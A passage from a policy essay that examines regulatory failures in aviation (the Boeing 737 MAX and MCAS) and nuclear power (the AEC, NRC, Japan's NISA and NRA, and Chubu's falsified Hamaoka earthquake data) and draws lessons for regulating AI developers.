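The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. In the early design, MCAS worked only at high speed, needed signals from two kinds of sensor and could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. One faulty sensor could now trigger the software repeatedly, as happened in both crashes.

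According to the inspector general, Boeing did not send the FAA any certification documents that described the change. The FAA's own flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided on pilot training said they did not. The FAA therefore let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. As with the ignition switch at General Motors, information held by one part of the government did not reach the people who needed it.

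The House transportation committee found in its September 2020 report that Boeing had commercial reasons to play down the MCAS software. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to move to the MAX. According to the minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and training. A Boeing employee with authority to act for the FAA agreed to a plan to describe MCAS outside the company as part of an existing system. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents with this authority said they had perceived undue pressure.

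The first failure was therefore that the FAA lacked accurate information. Boeing admitted in January 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged. The FAA had also been too little involved to judge MCAS independently, according to a 2019 panel of aviation regulators from several countries.

After the first crash the FAA knew much more, and the problem became its willingness to act. In December 2018 its own analysts estimated that without a fix, the 737 MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA had told airlines to remind pilots of an emergency procedure, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came three months later. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European regulator the day after that. The FAA followed on 13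 March, after most other countries had acted.

The FAA then kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months. Boeing estimated its losses at around $20 billion, and in January 2020 the Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said that the company's problems could take up to half a percentage point off US economic growth that year. A regulator can evidently impose a very expensive sanction on a champion once enough people have died. Prosecutors were more lenient. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, and avoided a conviction that could have complicated its military contracts. Prosecutors accused it in 2024 of breaking that agreement but dropped the case the following year in return for a further settlement.

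### What changed, and what it means for AI

In November 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. A December 2020 law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems like MCAS and any changes to them. The FAA must also approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and it may not delegate certification of new safety-critical features until it has examined them. Managers who pressure these employees can be fined.

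The FAA continued to delegate work to manufacturers. In 2019 its acting head told senators that doing all the work in-house would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The FAA's supervision also remained weak in places. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back the bolts that held it. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, found that the FAA had failed to deal with a repeated problem in Boeing's factory records. This time the FAA grounded similar aircraft within a day and capped Boeing's production for more than 18 months.

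AI regulators depend on developers at least as heavily as aviation regulators depended on Boeing. Developers in China and the EU assess their own models, and the EU's AI Office is too small to take over this work. Boeing's certifiers had a formal duty to the regulator, which AI developers' testers generally lack.

The history of MCAS also suggests that a regulator most needs to hear about changes that make a system more powerful after it has been assessed. MCAS was a modest system when the FAA formed its view of it, and Boeing then made it much more powerful. An AI developer can do the same by giving a model new tools or more training. China's registry of AI models would probably not record such a change.

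In other ways, aviation is easier to regulate than AI. The FAA had decades of detailed standards, and every crash left wreckage and flight recorders and led to a public investigation. After the incident in Wuhan, by contrast, passengers are still waiting for the city's findings. Regulators could also ground every 737 MAX, but they can't recall AI models that people have already downloaded.

Foreign regulators offer one safeguard for AI. In 2019, they had no stake in Boeing's success and grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did. The European regulator then carried out its own review before letting the aircraft return. China may not have acted purely for safety reasons, since it was building a competitor to the 737, but the aircraft was unsafe. The EU can similarly restrict an American AI model even if Washington is reluctant to.

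## Nuclear power: separating the regulator from the promoter

In the United States and Japan, the same public body in each country used to promote nuclear power and enforce its safety rules, much as South Korea's science ministry now does for AI. Congress split the American body into separate agencies in 1974. Japan's parliament, the Diet, took regulation away from the promoting ministry in 2012, after the Fukushima accident. Both governments supported the nuclear industry through research money and energy policy, but did not formally designate one company as a national champion. The Japanese state has also owned a majority of Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which runs the Fukushima plant, since 2012.

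### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took charge of America's nuclear weapons after the Second World War. A 1954 law also made it responsible for both encouraging civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the safety work, writes in its *History* that the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would hold back the industry's growth.

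By the late 1960s many critics thought that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was putting the growth of nuclear power ahead of regulation. In 1965 the AEC updated an old study of the worst possible reactor accident and found that a large modern plant could do far more damage than originally estimated, but it did not release the results until 1973. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's reading of a new environmental law made "a mockery of the Act", because its licensing boards would ignore environmental harm unless somebody raised it.

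The most damaging dispute was about emergency cooling. If a large pipe breaks, a reactor loses its cooling water, and a backup system must flood the core before the fuel melts. In small-scale tests in Idaho, most of the backup water escaped through the break without reaching the simulated core. The AEC replied, with some justification, that the test rig did not behave like a full-size reactor. But at public hearings in 1972 and 1973, engineers from its own laboratories testified that they also doubted the cooling rules. The AEC division that developed reactors also paid for safety research, so it controlled much of the information that the regulators needed. It had moved money from safety research on existing designs to a new type of reactor that the AEC wanted to build.

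On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law dividing the AEC, and the two new agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC took over regulation, while an agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 took over research and promotion. Safety was only one of the motives. According to a Senate committee report in the Ford Presidential Library, the law's first purpose was to consolidate the government's scattered energy research, which had become urgent after the 1973 oil crisis.

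### What the NRC did differently

The NRC inherited most of the AEC's legal powers over civilian reactors. It did not have to encourage the industry, as the AEC had, and it had its own budget for safety research, so the split mainly changed the regulator's willingness to act and its access to information. NRC (2014) credits the separation with "ensuring credible oversight", but the agency is not a neutral judge of the reform that created it.

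The early record of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is mixed. In January 1975 it ordered 23 reactors to shut down within 20 days so that inspectors could look for cracked pipes, but the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had given a similar order to 21 reactors four months earlier. In March 1979 the NRC shut five reactors because engineers had found an error in the calculations of whether their pipes would survive an earthquake. This is better evidence of a change, because the order was costly and nothing had broken, though nobody can show that the AEC would have let the reactors run.

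Two weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and the NRC had not made sure that operators at other plants learned from it. A presidential commission found that the NRC had kept some of the AEC's promotional outlook.

In a later lapse at Davis-Besse, in late 2001, NRC staff wanted the plant to shut by the end of the year for an inspection, but the NRC let it run until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's own inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced the delay, even though the NRC had by then been separate from the promoter for 27 years.

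### Japan's regulator before Fukushima

From 2001, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between regulating nuclear power and promoting it. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

The Diet appointed an independent commission with the power to demand documents. It interviewed more than 1,100 people and reported in July 2012 that the accident was man-made. Its most serious finding was that both NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all electricity at the plant. TEPCO had not protected the plant, and NISA knew this but did not order TEPCO to do so.

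The commission found similar failures in preparing for power cuts. In the early 1990s a government working group considered whether plants should be able to survive a long loss of electricity, and asked the utilities to draft the explanation of why this was unnecessary. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC made American plants prepare for losing large areas of a site and told Japanese officials about the measures, but NISA did not pass this information on to the utilities.

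The commission concluded that the utilities had captured their regulators, partly by lobbying through their trade federation. Because it had records of that lobbying, its conclusion comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's strict definition of capture than the AI cases do. In those cases, outsiders mostly infer influence from results. Three other investigations, including one by TEPCO, examined the accident. Their sponsors distrusted one another, but the reports mostly agreed on the underlying problems, although TEPCO's partly differed.

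NISA had weaknesses besides its place inside the ministry. The commission found that the agency lacked expertise and relied on the industry's knowledge, and the law gave it no clear power to make old reactors meet new standards. A separate agency with the same staff and law might also have missed the danger.

### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA in September 2012. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with the Diet's consent, and it is administratively part of the environment ministry. The reform let the NRA apply new standards to existing reactors, which it did from July 2013. Every reactor had to pass a new review before restarting.

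The NRA refused a restart for the first time on 13 November 2024, when it rejected the Tsuruga 2 reactor on Japan's west coast. The 2013 standards forbid important reactor buildings above an active fault. Expert panels concluded in 2013 and again in 2015 that Tsuruga 2 sat above such a fault, but its owner, Japan Atomic Power, disputed this (World Nuclear News' *Tsuruga 2 non-compliant with safety standards, regulator rules* (2024)) and applied to restart the reactor anyway. S&P Global's *Japan's NRA calls JAPC president to appear* (2024) reports that problems with the company's documents then held up the review for two years.

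Kamisawa's *Denial of Approval to Restart due to Active Fault* explains that the NRA could refuse approval because its reviewers could not rule out that the fault was active. The NRA did not have to prove that it was. Putting the burden of proof on the company makes refusal much easier for a regulator that knows less than the company does. An AI law could work the same way by requiring a developer to show that its model lacks a dangerous ability. None of the binding AI rules in China, the EU or South Korea goes that far.

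The public lost little when the NRA refused Tsuruga 2, because the reactor had been idle since 2011. TEPCO was a harder test, because the government needed the company's profits to help pay for the Fukushima accident, and TEPCO's best hope of profit was the huge Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. In 2021 the NRA forbade TEPCO to move or load fuel there (Kyodo News) after serious security failures, including an employee who had entered the control room with a colleague's pass. The ban lasted until December 2023, so a state regulator blocked a state-owned company's most valuable project for more than two and a half years. This is some of the best evidence that a government can own a firm without shielding it from regulation, provided that the official who gives the order is not also responsible for the government's shares. TEPCO restarted a reactor at the plant in 2026, the fifteenth in Japan to return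 since the accident, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026).

### Yielding on a deadline

The NRA has been less firm about protection against terrorism. Each plant must have a backup control room, pumps and other equipment to keep a reactor under control after an event such as an attack from the air. Utilities originally had until July 2018 to build these facilities. In 2016 the NRA extended the deadline to five years after the approval of each plant's construction plan.

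In 2019 the utilities asked for more time and the NRA refused, a decision The Japan Times (2019) praised in an editorial. As a result, Kyushu Electric, whose facility was late, shut down a working reactor at Sendai in March 2020.

In August 2026 the NRA changed the rule so that the five years start when a reactor begins operating. The change saved the Onagawa 2 reactor from a shutdown in December, according to Malay Mail (2026). Members of the public had objected that the NRA was giving in to the power companies. The industry group JAIF reported that the NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, had defended the change earlier in the year, before the NRA invited comments, by arguing that regulations cannot work if they become "unachievable". He had some evidence, since only one of the 12 reactors with finished facilities had met its original deadline.

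The other eleven also weaken his argument. Their owners built the facilities, probably faster than they would have without the threat of a shutdown. Under the new rule, a reactor can run for up to five years without the protection. The NRA refused to help plants that had already missed their deadlines, including another reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, which suggests it was not simply doing what TEPCO wanted. It also made the change openly, after asking for comments. But Sanae Takaichi's government was pressing for faster restarts at the time, and the NRA has not shown that the risk of attack had fallen since 2019.

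### The charge of excessive caution

Many supporters of nuclear power think that independent regulators are too strict. The public blames a safety agency for an accident but hardly ever for the coal smoke or high bills that follow when it keeps a reactor closed. An agency with no duty to promote the industry may therefore demand too much. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. He complained in the order that companies had completed only two of the reactors the NRC had authorised since 1978. Congress had already told the NRC in 2024 to add efficiency to its mission, so the regulator is regaining by law some of the AEC's concern for growth.

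The economists Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated that higher electricity prices from 2011 to 2014, after Japan closed its reactors, caused more deaths from cold than the accident itself did. This is a strong argument against leaving reactors idle, but a weaker one against an independent regulator, because nearly all of Japan's reactors had stopped before the NRA existed.

The American record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Utilities were cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and construction costs were rising. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 new reactors, but companies finished only two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, years late and at more than twice the planned cost. A shortage of licences can't explain why the other twelve weren't finished. Strict rules may still have made the designs more expensive, so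 the critics are probably right about part of the cost.

Blaming the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) for all the time Japan's reactors have stayed closed would overstate how strict it is, because the need for local consent, lawsuits and the utilities' own failures have also caused delays. TEPCO's units 6 and 7 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, for example, passed the main safety review in 2017 but stayed closed afterwards, partly because of the company's security failures.

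### How much the separation itself achieved

The United States and Japan both split their agencies after losing public trust, but they changed much else around the same time, so a fall in accidents after either split would be weak evidence that the split itself improved safety. American operators set up their own inspection body after Three Mile Island, and the NRC stationed inspectors at every plant. Japan gave its new regulator stronger powers as well as independence, and the Fukushima accident made everyone more careful.

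Japan's old and new nuclear regulators handled similar warnings differently. In 2000 an inspector told the industry ministry that TEPCO had concealed damage at its reactors. Officials took two years to make the matter public and gave the inspector's name to the company. About 25 years later, another whistleblower warned the NRA about Chubu Electric, which was applying to restart two reactors at its Hamaoka plant. The NRA investigated for months and suspended its review of the application in December 2025, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). Independence probably contributed to the better response, but Japan had also passed a law protecting whistleblowers in the meantime.

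Regulators that also promoted nuclear power could be strict once a problem was public. Japan's was a ministry with both roles when the scandal broke in 2002, and TEPCO still had to close all 17 of its reactors for inspections. Separation seems to matter more before anything has gone visibly wrong, as with the five American reactors in 1979 or the fault under Tsuruga 2. That is also when favoured firms had the greatest advantage in Fisman and Wang's study of worker deaths.

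### Borrowed experts and chosen data

The 1974 law sent most of the AEC's technical staff and its national laboratories to the promoting agency. The NRC still pays Department of Energy laboratories to do much of its research. In Japan, most of the NRA's first employees came from NISA. Even if no minister could give it orders, a new AI regulator would have to recruit from the developers or rely on their tests, as the EU's AI Office partly does.

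Governments can also take decisions back from the regulator. In February 2023 the NRA agreed to remove the limit on reactors' working lives from the law it enforces. World Nuclear News' *NRA approves use of Japanese reactors beyond 60 years* reports that the limit had been 40 years, with one extension of up to 20. The commissioners usually decide unanimously, but one voted against the change, objecting that no new scientific finding justified it. The limit moved to a law administered by the industry ministry, which promotes nuclear power. The ministry now decides how long a reactor may run, although the NRA must still find it safe.

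Hamaoka shows how badly an operator can mislead a separate regulator. The plant stands where scientists expect a very large earthquake, and its operator, Chubu, had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might face. Chubu told the NRA that it had simulated 20 earthquakes and used the one closest to the average. According to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), employees had first picked the earthquake they wanted, then chosen 19 others to make it look average. Outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments.

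The trick is easy with enough simulations. Suppose 200 of them produce shaking with an average strength of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 150. About 50 will fall below 900. An engineer who wants a figure of 900 can pick a result of 900 and find 19 others that also average 900, and the set of 20 will look honestly chosen. To guard against this, a regulator has to see all 200 results or choose the 20 itself. A regulator faces the same problem when an AI developer runs a safety test many times and reports only some of the runs.

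The falsification began by 2012, and managers dismissed internal warnings in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The NRA broadly accepted the earthquake figures in 2023. Employees felt pressure from senior managers over the slow review, so the NRA's thoroughness may have added to the temptation to cheat.

Chubu's president and chairman resigned in September 2026, and the company withdrew its applications. In November it gave its improvement plan to the industry minister and announced disciplinary action against seven former executives (*Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026)). Chubu intends to apply again, and the NRA will then have to judge new earthquake figures from the same company.
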